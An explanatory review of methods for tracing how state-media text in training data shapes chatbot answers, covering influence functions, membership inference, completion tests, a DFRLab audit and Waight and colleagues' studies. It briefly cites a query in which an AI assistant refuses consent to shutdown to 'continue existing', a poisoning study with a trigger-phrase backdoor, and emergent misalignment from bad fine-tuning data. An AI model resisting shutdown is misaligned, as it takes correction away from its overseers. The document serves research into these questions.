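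All these methods can work from the finished model. SOURCE and MAGIC instead follow a document's effect through the training run, so they can take account of when the model read it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for the simplest training rule, in which each step moves the parameters against the gradient by an amount set by the learning rate η:

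effect on the query ≈ η × gradient(query) · (I − ηH) · (I − ηH) · … · gradient(z)

The formula has one bracketed factor for each training step after the one that used the document. I stands for "no change", and H is the curvature at that step. In a model with one parameter where ηH is 0.1, each later step leaves 90% of the document's remaining effect. After ten steps 35% of the effect remains, and after fifty about 0.5%. Two identical articles can therefore have very different influence if one appears early in training and the other near the end.

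SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC replays the run and traces the query's loss backwards through every step, which gives the exact effect of a very small change in a document's weight. This requires recovering the model's state at each step. The original version stores few states but repeats much of the computation. Quirke and colleagues added a faster version that stores a number of states proportional to √N for a run of N steps.

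Most developers train with AdamW, which departs from the simple rule by using running averages of past gradients to rescale the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues rewrote the scoring formula for AdamW, and the new scores agreed better with actual retraining in all four of their test settings.

| Method | Main simplification | What the investigator stores | Access needed besides the documents |
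|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, TracIn | Ignores curvature | Nothing extra, or several checkpoints for TracIn | Final weights; checkpoints for TracIn |
| TRAK, TrackStar | Compresses gradients | A short gradient for every document | Final weights; TrackStar also uses the optimizer's averages |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Splits curvature into factors | Two tables per layer, and more for EK-FAC | Final weights |
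| SOURCE | Treats segments of training as constant | A few checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each segment | Checkpoints and learning rates |
| MAGIC | Considers only very small changes of weight | States saved while replaying the run | Starting weights, order of the data and all training settings |

The last column matters for tracing propaganda. The developers of Llama and Qwen have released only final checkpoints, so Quirke and colleagues say that SOURCE and MAGIC are useful on these models only for fine-tuning, meaning extra training that the investigator does. An outsider has neither the weights nor the training documents of a commercial chatbot, and so cannot use any method in the table.

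### From shared words to shared themes

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image classifier with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto used EK-FAC on language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They further reduced the computation by calculating each training gradient once for dozens of queries. For some searches, they also first discarded text that shared few distinctive words with the query. With this filter, the results again depend partly on wording, which the method is supposed to avoid.

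In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. Another, about a coalition crisis in Israel, said a government had no right to "continue existing".

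The 52-billion-parameter model gave very different results. Its most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the crew of a spacecraft prepares to leave behind Hal, the ship's computer. The second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both are about wanting to go on living, but they share little wording with the query, so OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, would not have found them.

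In larger models, text in one language also had more influence on output in another. This is a strong argument for using the counterfactual view to study propaganda, because the source of an English answer may be a Russian or Chinese text. But Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training data, so they may have missed passages that were more influential.

They also found that influence was usually spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few, and that typical answers did not come from memorising a handful of texts. An investigator who expects to find a single article responsible may therefore get a long list of passages that each contributed a little.

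Surprisingly, a passage had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. For example, if the prompt is "Oren Vask used the money to buy" and the model continues with "a vineyard", an article stating that the vineyard's new owner is Oren Vask might get an influence score close to zero, although it contains the same accusation.

Another weakness comes from averaging over a whole document. Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts and found that the evidence for each fact lay in a few tokens of a document, where hundreds of irrelevant tokens could obscure it. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 contributes almost nothing. Such tokens can be the ones that state a claim the model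 has learned well. Using the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], as the loss removes this factor. In one of their examples, this moved a document that stated the fact from rank 582 out of 1,000 to rank 1.

### Tools and costs in 2026

Researchers no longer have to program these methods themselves, because Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, includes the first open-source versions of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. An investigator can store gradients for reuse or score documents while streaming them, which takes little disk space but must be repeated for each new query. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that time and hardware allow, because in their tests the methods that needed less computation matched the results of retraining less closely. On one machine with eight A100 processors, Bergson handled models of up to 72 billion parameters with gradient similarity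 and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

Dattri-LLM, from the University of Illinois and Google, ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 processors. It saves computing resources partly through how it represents gradients. For each layer, the program can build the full gradient or keep two smaller tables that multiply out to it. Both options give the same scores, so for each calculation the program uses the one it estimates will use fewer computing resources.

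That test used only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 260,000 tokens. Using EK-FAC on a 32-billion-parameter model, dattri-LLM processed 16.1 passages a second. At that speed, four processors would need about 21 years to get through the 5.5 trillion tokens on which Olmo 3 was pretrained, and a thousand processors would need about a month. A large developer could afford this for an important investigation, especially if it combined many queries in one pass, but few universities or newsrooms could.

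Following the training run is harder still. Liu, Zhou and colleagues timed several methods using one B200 processor with 183 gigabytes of memory, and a terabyte of disk. The training run used 512 passages of 128 tokens each and lasted only 16 steps. The table shows how many seconds each method took to score those passages for 64 queries. EK-FAC was run with dattri-LLM and the other methods with Bergson.

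| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Olmo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 34 | 289 | 368 |
| EK-FAC | 17 | 447 | 3,444 |
| SOURCE | 846 | 28,026 | Out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

MAGIC can handle larger models if the investigator trains only a small set of added parameters. Quirke and colleagues used it this way on a 7-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens of fine-tuning data. For pretraining data, researchers often score only a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens but sampled 5 million sentences for scoring, because scoring the full set would have taken too much compute. A sample can show what sort of text matters, but it will usually miss any particular article.

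### Asking about a slant instead of a sentence

A slant is a pattern across many sentences, but the formula needs a query with a gradient, and the obvious choice is a single sentence that the chatbot wrote. If the query is one flattering answer about the Chinese government, the top documents may have more to do with something like a date or city name in the answer than with its slant.

One solution is to average the gradients of many answers, so that what they have in common counts for more than their individual details. Bergson supports this, and it can also weight the gradients by a judge's scores. The investigator has the model write several answers to the same prompt, and a second language model, the judge, scores how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The investigator does not have to supply an example of a perfectly slanted answer, but the result depends on how the judge scores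 slant.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the sentence with a direction inside the model. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v in these lists that corresponds to a trait, for example by training a simple classifier, or probe, to separate texts that show the trait from texts that do not. The dot product of v with the activations a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present in a text x. Concept Influence uses the gradient of that measurement as the query:

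score(z) = gradient(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ · gradient(z)

The rest of the calculation is the same, but the sign has the opposite meaning, because a strong trait corresponds to a high activation, while a well-predicted sentence corresponds to a low loss. The investigator still supplies a text x, but the score now concerns the trait in that text rather than its exact wording.

Kowal and colleagues tried this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on sets such as bad medical advice and insecure code, with harmless examples making up half of each set. They then ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, and trained again. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced the trait they called "evil" more than removing those chosen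 by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% often made a model more "evil" than training on the whole set.

One query shows why the direction helps. A fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and privacy in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, which were much closer to the trait.

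The new query does not make the calculation faster. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, not counting the time needed to invert the Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that two much simpler scores approximate it. One measures how much further a training answer lies along v than the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning, and took 142 seconds. The other measures only how far the training answer lies along v, and took 57 seconds. Both did well when the training examples resembled the test questions. When the examples were faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, the faster score sometimes completely failed to find the harmful ones.

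An investigator could use the same approach to look for the sources of a pro-government slant, using a direction that separates flattering answers about the Chinese government from critical ones. However, Kowal and colleagues worked only with fine-tuning data and with traits much cruder than a political slant. The investigator would also have to choose the probe's examples carefully. If the flattering texts came from newspapers and the critical ones from blogs, the direction might mostly represent newspaper style, and the search would return newspaper articles regardless of their politics.

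## The view that the model's own responses show what it learned

An investigator who has neither the corpus nor the weights can still query the model. Training raises the probability of the tokens in each training text, so an article from the corpus should be more predictable to the model than a similar article from elsewhere. On this view, unusual predictability is evidence that the model learned the text. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) designed a test of this kind in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* because developers had become reluctant to disclose the contents of their training data.

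### Measuring how predictable a text is

Membership inference scores a text by how predictable it is to the model. The simplest score is the average loss L, the mean of −log p over the text's tokens. Some papers report perplexity, e^L, which ranks texts in the same order. A low value of either suggests that the text was in the training data.

A text can also have a low loss for other reasons. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) sorted 200,000 texts generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by perplexity. The most predictable ones included memorised documents, such as a common software licence, but also many that the model had not memorised, often because they repeated themselves. One remedy is to divide the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program that shortens repeated material:

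zlib score = L / compressed size in bytes

Suppose a page repeating one slogan has a loss of 0.4 and compresses to 40 bytes, while a news paragraph of the same length has a loss of 2 and compresses to 400 bytes. The page has the lower loss, but the paragraph has the lower zlib score (0.005 against 0.01), so the paragraph looks more like training text under the zlib score.

Compression does not help with a stock sentence that contains no repetition. Shi and colleagues proposed looking only at the least predictable tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while a training text contains fewer of them. Their score is

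Min-K% = average of log p over the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities

A value closer to zero suggests membership. In their trials, k = 20 worked best.

Another approach uses a reference model, which has not trained on the text, to judge how predictable the text is anyway. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, write this score as a ratio:

Λ = probability of the text under the target model / probability under the reference model

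The scores can conflict, as in this invented example. The model has trained on "Vask secretly bought a vineyard" but not on "Talks will resume next week", and each word is one token.

| | Vask secretly bought a vineyard | Talks will resume next week |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's probabilities | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Reference model's probabilities | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 |
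| Average loss | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Min-K% (k = 20) | −2.30 | −3.00 |
| Ratio to the reference model | 4,000 | 1.3 |

The target model's five probabilities multiply to 0.004 for both sentences, so the average loss cannot distinguish them. With five tokens and k = 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely token, which is "Vask" in one sentence and "Talks" in the other, and it correctly ranks the sentence about Vask higher. But if "Talks" had a probability of 0.2, the second sentence would score −1.61 and Min-K% would wrongly rank it higher. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made of common words for training text. The ratio avoids this mistake because the reference model gives the stock sentence almost the same probability as the target model does.

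It is hard to find a reference model that resembles the target model but has not trained on the text. Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to train one, and for comparison they used smaller models from the same family, such as LLaMA-7B for LLaMA-65B. Models in a family usually share much of their training data, so the smaller one may also have learned the article about Vask, which would lower the ratio. An older model with an earlier training cutoff would not have seen the article, but it would also give low probabilities to any name that became known after its cutoff. Many recent texts would therefore get a high ratio whether or not the target model had trained on them.

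Every score also needs a threshold. To set one for GPT-3, Shi and colleagues used excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and from 50 books first published in 2023, too late to be in the training data. They then tested excerpts from 100 copyrighted books, and for nearly 90 of the books, the test classified more than half of the excerpts as training text. The threshold matters a great deal in a large search. Wu and Cao describe one with a false-positive rate of about 10%. Applied to 10,000 propaganda articles, it would flag about 1,000 even if the model had trained on none of them.

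Rewording may not hide a text from these tests. Min-K% separated older Wikipedia articles from new ones almost as well after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. This could help an investigator detect propaganda that was reworded to hide its source, but a high score for a Pravda article might also come from another site's version of the story. Some of the separation may be due to the articles' different dates, since a model can assign higher probabilities to text about older events without having trained on a particular page about them.

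### Estimating predictability from generated text

Many commercial chatbots return only text, without token probabilities, but an investigator can estimate the probability of a word by giving the model the same opening many times and counting how often the word comes next. Earlier methods sampled long continuations and counted the n-grams they shared with the real one. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, point out two problems with these methods. After a few words, the continuation depends on what the model has already written and drifts away from the text being tested. Exact matching also counts a related word as a miss, such as "villa" where the article has "vineyard".

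With their method, SimMIA, the investigator asks for one word at a time. For each position in the article, the model receives the real words up to that point and produces several candidates for the next one. Each candidate gets a score for how close it is in meaning to the real word. The investigator then repeats the procedure with a preface made of several other texts that are known not to be in the training data. Such a preface lowers the scores of training texts more than those of unseen texts, so the final score compares the two runs:

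SimMIA = − average over all words of (score with the preface / score without it)

A result of −0.6 is therefore stronger evidence of membership than one of −0.9. Chatbots normally answer a text instead of continuing it, so Yi and Li had to instruct the commercial models to return only the next word.

*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates the real word's probability from the sampled words. An exact match counts as 1. Any other word counts as e^((c − 1)/τ), where c is its similarity to the real word and τ controls how much credit near-matches get. A τ of about 0.2 worked well. In an example where the real word is "vineyard", ten samples might contain "vineyard" four times, "villa" three times, and three unrelated words. If "villa" has a similarity of 0.8 and the unrelated words 0, each "villa" counts as 0.37 and each unrelated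 word as 0.007. The estimate is then (4 + 3 × 0.37 + 3 × 0.007) / 10, or about 0.51. Averaging the logarithms of these estimates gives something close to the ordinary loss. The method also uses a second preface, made of known training texts, and scores an article by how much its result differs between the two prefaces.

*Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) uses AI agents to devise the scoring formula. The formula can use only the text, including its real ending, and 100 endings sampled from the model.

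These methods can detect some training text in commercial models, but results are not yet consistent between studies. Yi and Li found that SimMIA scored a training text above an unseen one in 86.7% of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5; guessing would give 50%. Niu and colleagues ran SimMIA on the same benchmark and model and got 60.5%.

The results depend heavily on the texts used in the prefaces. Niu and colleagues normally used seven known training texts and seven known unseen ones. When they swapped three from each group, the results were no better than guessing. Correctly labelled texts of the wrong kind, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub, did only slightly better. To test a Pravda article, an investigator would therefore need similar articles known to be in or out of the training data. Articles published after the training cutoff can serve as the unseen ones, but known training texts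 are harder to find for a commercial model. Artificial substitutes worked moderately well. The tests covered only English, and most of the network's articles are in other languages.

Sampling is also slow and expensive. Taking ten samples per word with no preface, and ten more with each of the two prefaces, requires 18,000 requests for a 600-word article. Takahashi and Ishihara (2025), in *Fast-MIA*, timed several tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. On the same set of short texts, computing average loss took 12 seconds, while a method based on sampled continuations took more than two hours.

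### Asking the model to finish a text

A completion test is easier to judge than a membership score, because anyone can compare the model's version with the original. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes a typical test, which used 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile, the open corpus on which GPT-Neo was trained. The researchers gave the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it generate 20 versions of the next 50, and kept the most probable one. About half of these matched the original exactly. A 6-billion-parameter model reached 71% with the same procedure. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary text, because the benchmark's designers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract.

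Models generally reproduce more memorised text when they get a longer opening, or prefix, but the prefix must not give away the answer. In an extreme case from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 to repeat a passage contained in the prompt, and it repeated training passages and unseen passages equally often. A headline in the prompt can give away part of the answer, because the first sentence of a news story often repeats the headline's names and claims. Testing only the start of a text can also miss passages that the model has memorised further on, so Cooper and colleagues move through a whole book in overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prefix and the 50 tokens that follow.

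A completion that differs from the original by a word or two may still show memorisation, so investigators need a measure of how close it is. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts differ. The edit distance is the fewest token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Suppose the article has "sold donated vaccines to buy a vineyard" and the model writes "sold the donated vaccines to buy a vineyard". The extra word shifts everything after it, so six of the first seven positions differ, but the edit distance is only 1. Edit distance therefore suits news copy better, since reprints often differ in a few small ways. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits in a passage of 50 tokens.

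One attempt is often not enough, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. If the model produces the passage with probability p on each try, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage with probability p = 0.01 of appearing on each try usually won't appear on the first, but 299 tries give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) recommends reporting the number of tries and the chance of success together. An investigator with access to the passage's token probabilities can multiply them to calculate p directly. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the measure that also counts completions within a chosen distance of the original.

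### Ruling out text that any model could guess

Some completions require no memory of a particular document. The examples that Liu and colleagues collected include a calendar and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated one of their experiments on a small OLMo 2 model, found that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. State media have their own boilerplate, such as officials' full titles and standard descriptions of a war.

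Cooper and colleagues deal with this by running the same test on matched controls, similar texts that the model cannot have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and its training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the controls, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A long match is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than a short one, although it occurs less often.

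Controls also allow an investigator to choose the false-positive rate in advance. The investigator measures the model's probability for the text under test and for N controls, then calculates

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If an RT article scores higher than all 99 controls, the p-value is 1/100, meaning that an unseen article of the same kind would outscore them all only 1% of the time. With 19 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 5%. The calculation assumes that the controls are comparable to the article. For RT, good controls would be stories on the same subject published after the model's training cutoff, with any quotations from older stories removed.

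Controls can also reveal many memorised passages that a completion test would miss. Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with those for a later novel by the same author. They found that 68.5% of the older book lay in passages with a higher probability than any original passage in the newer one, but only 12.3% lay in passages that the model would reliably produce within 100,000 tries. They found almost no sign of memorisation for *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data.

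Liu and colleagues showed that models can complete passages even after every exact copy has been removed from the training corpus, which seems to make the test unreliable. Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on near-copies has, in effect, been trained on the passage. This is reasonable if the question is whether the model learned the wording, but it does not help an investigator who wants to know which website supplied it.

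### The DFRLab audit

In an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab applied a completion test to material from influence operations. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from known operations, then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of particular articles. A base model has not gone through post-training, so it continues a text instead of replying to it. Post-training makes memorised text harder to see but does not erase it. Nasr and colleagues, whose work Al Sahili and colleagues summarise, recovered training text from ChatGPT, which has gone through post-training.

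| Material | What Common Crawl held | What Llama produced |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network's English site | 37 pages in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No adequate test possible, because most Pravda pages are newer than the model |
| RT article on American "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost the exact text |
| Doppelgänger's Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | None of the text |
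| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | None of the text |
| Press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, on Glassbridge domains | The full text | Almost the exact text |

DFRLab attributes the growth in Pravda pages partly to the site's design. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, known as a sitemap, which makes them easy to copy in bulk. The Glassbridge sites' use of JavaScript made their pages harder to copy in bulk, apparently by accident.

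The 40,000 pages are a tiny part of Common Crawl, which holds over 300 billion pages. They are also few compared with what the network publishes. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. Openly state-run outlets are much better represented. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a family of open corpora built from Common Crawl.

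DFRLab expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", but the audit does not test this. The pages could make a difference on narrow subjects that few other pages cover, if they survive the developers' filters. DFRLab also cites a 2025 study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. But those documents taught models to produce nonsense after a rare trigger phrase, which is quite different from changing an answer on a subject that many other pages discuss.

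The RT article is the strongest case, because a match this long is convincing even without a control. DFRLab thinks the 17 archived copies probably explain why Llama memorised it. Repetition does make memorisation more likely. After Al Sahili and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra training on emails, it could complete 33.5% of the phone numbers that had appeared once in that training and 73.6% of those that had appeared five times. But Meta removes duplicates before training, so the archived page may have appeared in Llama's training far fewer than 17 times.

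The evidence for the press release, which announced a CGTN documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, is more mixed. DFRLab stresses that Llama produced the correct title, "The Legacy of War", even when the researchers changed the model's settings. The title alone would be weak evidence, because a model might produce those four ordinary words from the subject. The near-exact text around it is better evidence, and so are the phone numbers of public relations firms linked to Glassbridge, which Llama also reproduced and which nobody could work out from context.

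DFRLab describes only a few successful completions and gives no success rate, so the audit shows that some state media text reached Llama but not how much. Matched controls would have helped most with the shorter matches. The negative results are harder to interpret, because Llama may have memorised some Doppelgänger passages that were too improbable to appear in DFRLab's attempts. The test therefore does not fully support the report's heading that Doppelgänger "has made little progress in compromising LLMs".

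The model's age also limits the audit, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared. DFRLab chose this older model because developers rarely release large base models. The audit is therefore evidence that Llama learned from RT and CGTN, but for the Pravda network it shows only that the text was available to developers.

Even a perfect completion doesn't show what a chatbot would tell its users. A model that can recite the RT article when given its first sentence may still reject the claim when asked whether the laboratories existed. Waight and colleagues also used completion tests, on phrases from Chinese state media, and combined them with comparisons of models' answers to political questions.

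## The view that influence shows only across many outputs

A government can influence a chatbot without teaching it any particular sentence. If thousands of articles each push a model slightly towards praising that government, the model's answers may become slanted in a way that no text search or completion test can connect to any one article. On this view, an investigator should compare many answers and check whether they differ in the way that training on state media would produce.

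Waight and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in their *Nature* article of May 2026, which contains six studies. They write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", because each result could have a more innocent explanation. They argue that the influence of state-controlled media explains all six results together better than anything else does.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What it adds to the argument |
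|---|---|---|
| 1 | An open corpus of Chinese web pages | State text gets into the kind of data developers use |
| 2 | GPT and Claude models completing official phrases | Commercial models have probably learned such text |
| 3 | An open-weight model with extra training on state news | Such text can make a model's answers more favorable |
| 4 | The same political questions in Chinese and in English | Commercial models show the difference that study 3 predicts |
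| 5 | Questions from real users | The difference does not depend on the researchers' own questions |
| 6 | 37 countries other than China | The pattern is not peculiar to China |

Researchers can inspect the data or change the training only in open systems. The studies of commercial models therefore look for signs that the same process occurred in those models, and no single model goes through all six.

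### State text in an open corpus

CulturaX is an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, made by cleaning text from Common Crawl and removing duplicates. Waight and colleagues compared its 189 million Chinese documents with their two collections of state-coordinated media by counting shared five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Only 0.04% of the documents are pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Removing duplicates may have deleted some Wikipedia pages and kept other sites' copies, so the researchers also searched for Wikipedia's text wherever it appeared. They found it in 0.13% of documents, about a twelfth of the share that matched state media.

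The share is much higher among documents about politics. Of those that mention a particular leader or institution, such as Xi Jinping or the National People's Congress, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Some of this contrast is unavoidable because government scripts focus on politics and contain little that a page about football could match. Waight and colleagues repeated the search with a broader collection of 7.2 million articles from the Xinhua news agency and 89,793 transcripts from state television's evening news. More of the football and weather pages matched this time, but political pages still matched more often.

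Known government and news domains account for 12% of the matches and 7.6% of all the Chinese documents, so they are only moderately overrepresented among the matches. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its training data, so it is unclear from these figures whether either company trained on similar data.

### Official phrases in commercial models

Waight and colleagues looked for state text in commercial models by having three GPT and two Claude models complete phrases. They used a statistical procedure to select the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and about as many that best distinguished the other text. Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and supplied the rest. The researchers set the models to give their most probable continuation and excluded refusals.

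A phrase counted as memorised if the character edit distance between the model's ending and the real one, divided by the length of the longer of the two, was below 0.4. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the control phrases. With a stricter limit of 0.2, about half of the completions still counted.

The control phrases make this a fairly demanding comparison. Many of them are notices that websites copy from each other, such as the statement that republishing an article does not imply agreement with it. In a sample of about 9.5 million web documents, 44% of the control openings had only one ending, compared with 6% of the state openings. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed at least as many of them.

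The limit of 0.4 is generous, however. In one example, the prompt stops after Xi Jinping's name in "Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era". The model completed the name of the doctrine, then continued with different words from the original. The rest of the name made up 13 of the 20 characters. Replacing the other seven gives a distance of 0.35, so the phrase counted as memorised. A model could have learned that name from almost any text about Chinese politics, including a critical one.

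Longer passages are better evidence that a model learned from whole articles. Waight and colleagues randomly picked three consecutive sentences from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 near-copies of 37 different passages, and Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the near-copies. Eight of the 50 are telegrams of condolence from Xi, which follow a fixed formula, so a model might have put them together from other telegrams. But Opus also reproduced the ending of a passage about training legal officials exactly. The researchers wanted only to show that some such articles had reached the models, and a few good examples are enough to show that.

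### Training a model on the source

To find out whether state media also changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained an open-weight model further on it. They chose Meta's Llama 2 13B because its original training data contained very little Chinese and therefore almost no Chinese state media.

They prepared three collections of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
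- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random CulturaX documents of similar length, without those that overlapped with state-coordinated media

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection. They trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then gave each saved version, and the original model, the same post-training in English. They asked every version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favorable to China.

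The new version's win rate is the share of questions on which its answer is more favorable. A rate of 50% would mean no overall change. After only 6,400 scripted examples, the win rate was almost 80%, or about 115 of the 144 questions. Unscripted news and general web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so.

A win rate measures how often answers changed, but not by how much. One question was whether local elections in China are fair and just. The original model's answer was that they were "to a certain extent". Training on scripted news produced an answer that called them fair and just without reservation and added that the government severely punishes misconduct. Training on unscripted news produced an answer that also called them fair, but mentioned that candidates need government approval. Even training on general web text produced an answer that called them fair and just,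 and described the electoral system as multi-party. When GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing it with the original model's, scripted news again had the largest effect.

This method tests the influence of a whole source by comparing models trained with and without it, and it takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used a model that fits on a single A100 processor. All three copies started from the same model and had the same post-training, so the differences between them must come from the text. The comparison of scripted with unscripted news is less exact, because the articles were matched on topics as broad as "business and finance". Some of the difference could be due to which events the government chose to script.

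The extra training came late, when text tends to have more influence, so the effect is probably larger than it would be in a commercial model. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and say the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. All three copies received their Chinese text at the same stage, so timing does not explain why scripted news had the largest effect.

One of *Nature*'s anonymous referees objected that commercial models learn from a huge mixture in which government text is a small part, while the model in this experiment was further trained on almost nothing else. Waight and colleagues replied that government text makes up a large share of what CulturaX contains on sensitive subjects, that two of their three collections were not scripted news, and that post-training followed the extra training. This only partly answers the objection, because they did not train any copy of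 the model on scripted news mixed with other text in realistic proportions.

In the experiment, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese changed the model's answers most when the questions were in Chinese. Answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, changed the next most, and answers in English changed less. If state media has influenced a commercial model, its answers about China should therefore be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

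### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 in a preregistered study. They asked it 70 questions about China in English and Chinese, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated every answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language, without knowing which answer came from which prompt. The assistants knew Chinese politics well but had no written rules for judging which answer was more favorable.

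They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that were not about China, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. That figure is an average, and most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt for some of these questions and the one to the English prompt for others.

The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them test more systems on a similar set of 828 questions about six countries. The table shows the results for China.

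| Model | Judge | Share of comparisons in which the Chinese-prompted answer was more favorable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Waight and colleagues point out that the difference is greater in the larger models, which are also the two that judged their own answers. A model's preference for its own writing would not produce this result, since both answers in each pair came from the same model, but a judge might share the slant it is supposed to detect. The researchers checked for such errors by having three assistants label a sample of the pairs, then using a statistical method to correct the full results. The corrected figures were similar. The judge's figure for GPT-3.5 is also close to the one from the human raters, although the two sets of questions were not identical.

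Across the four models, answers about the United States and Britain were not clearly more favorable in either language. Answers about Russia and North Korea were more favorable in Chinese in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model. This would fit with Chinese state media, which defends other authoritarian governments.

Researchers tend to ask blunter questions than ordinary users do. Waight and colleagues therefore took 822 Chinese prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT. After a referee pointed out that these volunteers might be unusual, the team added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the commercial models they tested gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

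The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat begin with a prompt about Chinese politics. In almost half of a sample of these, the user wanted the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so any slant could also reach people who had never used the chatbot.

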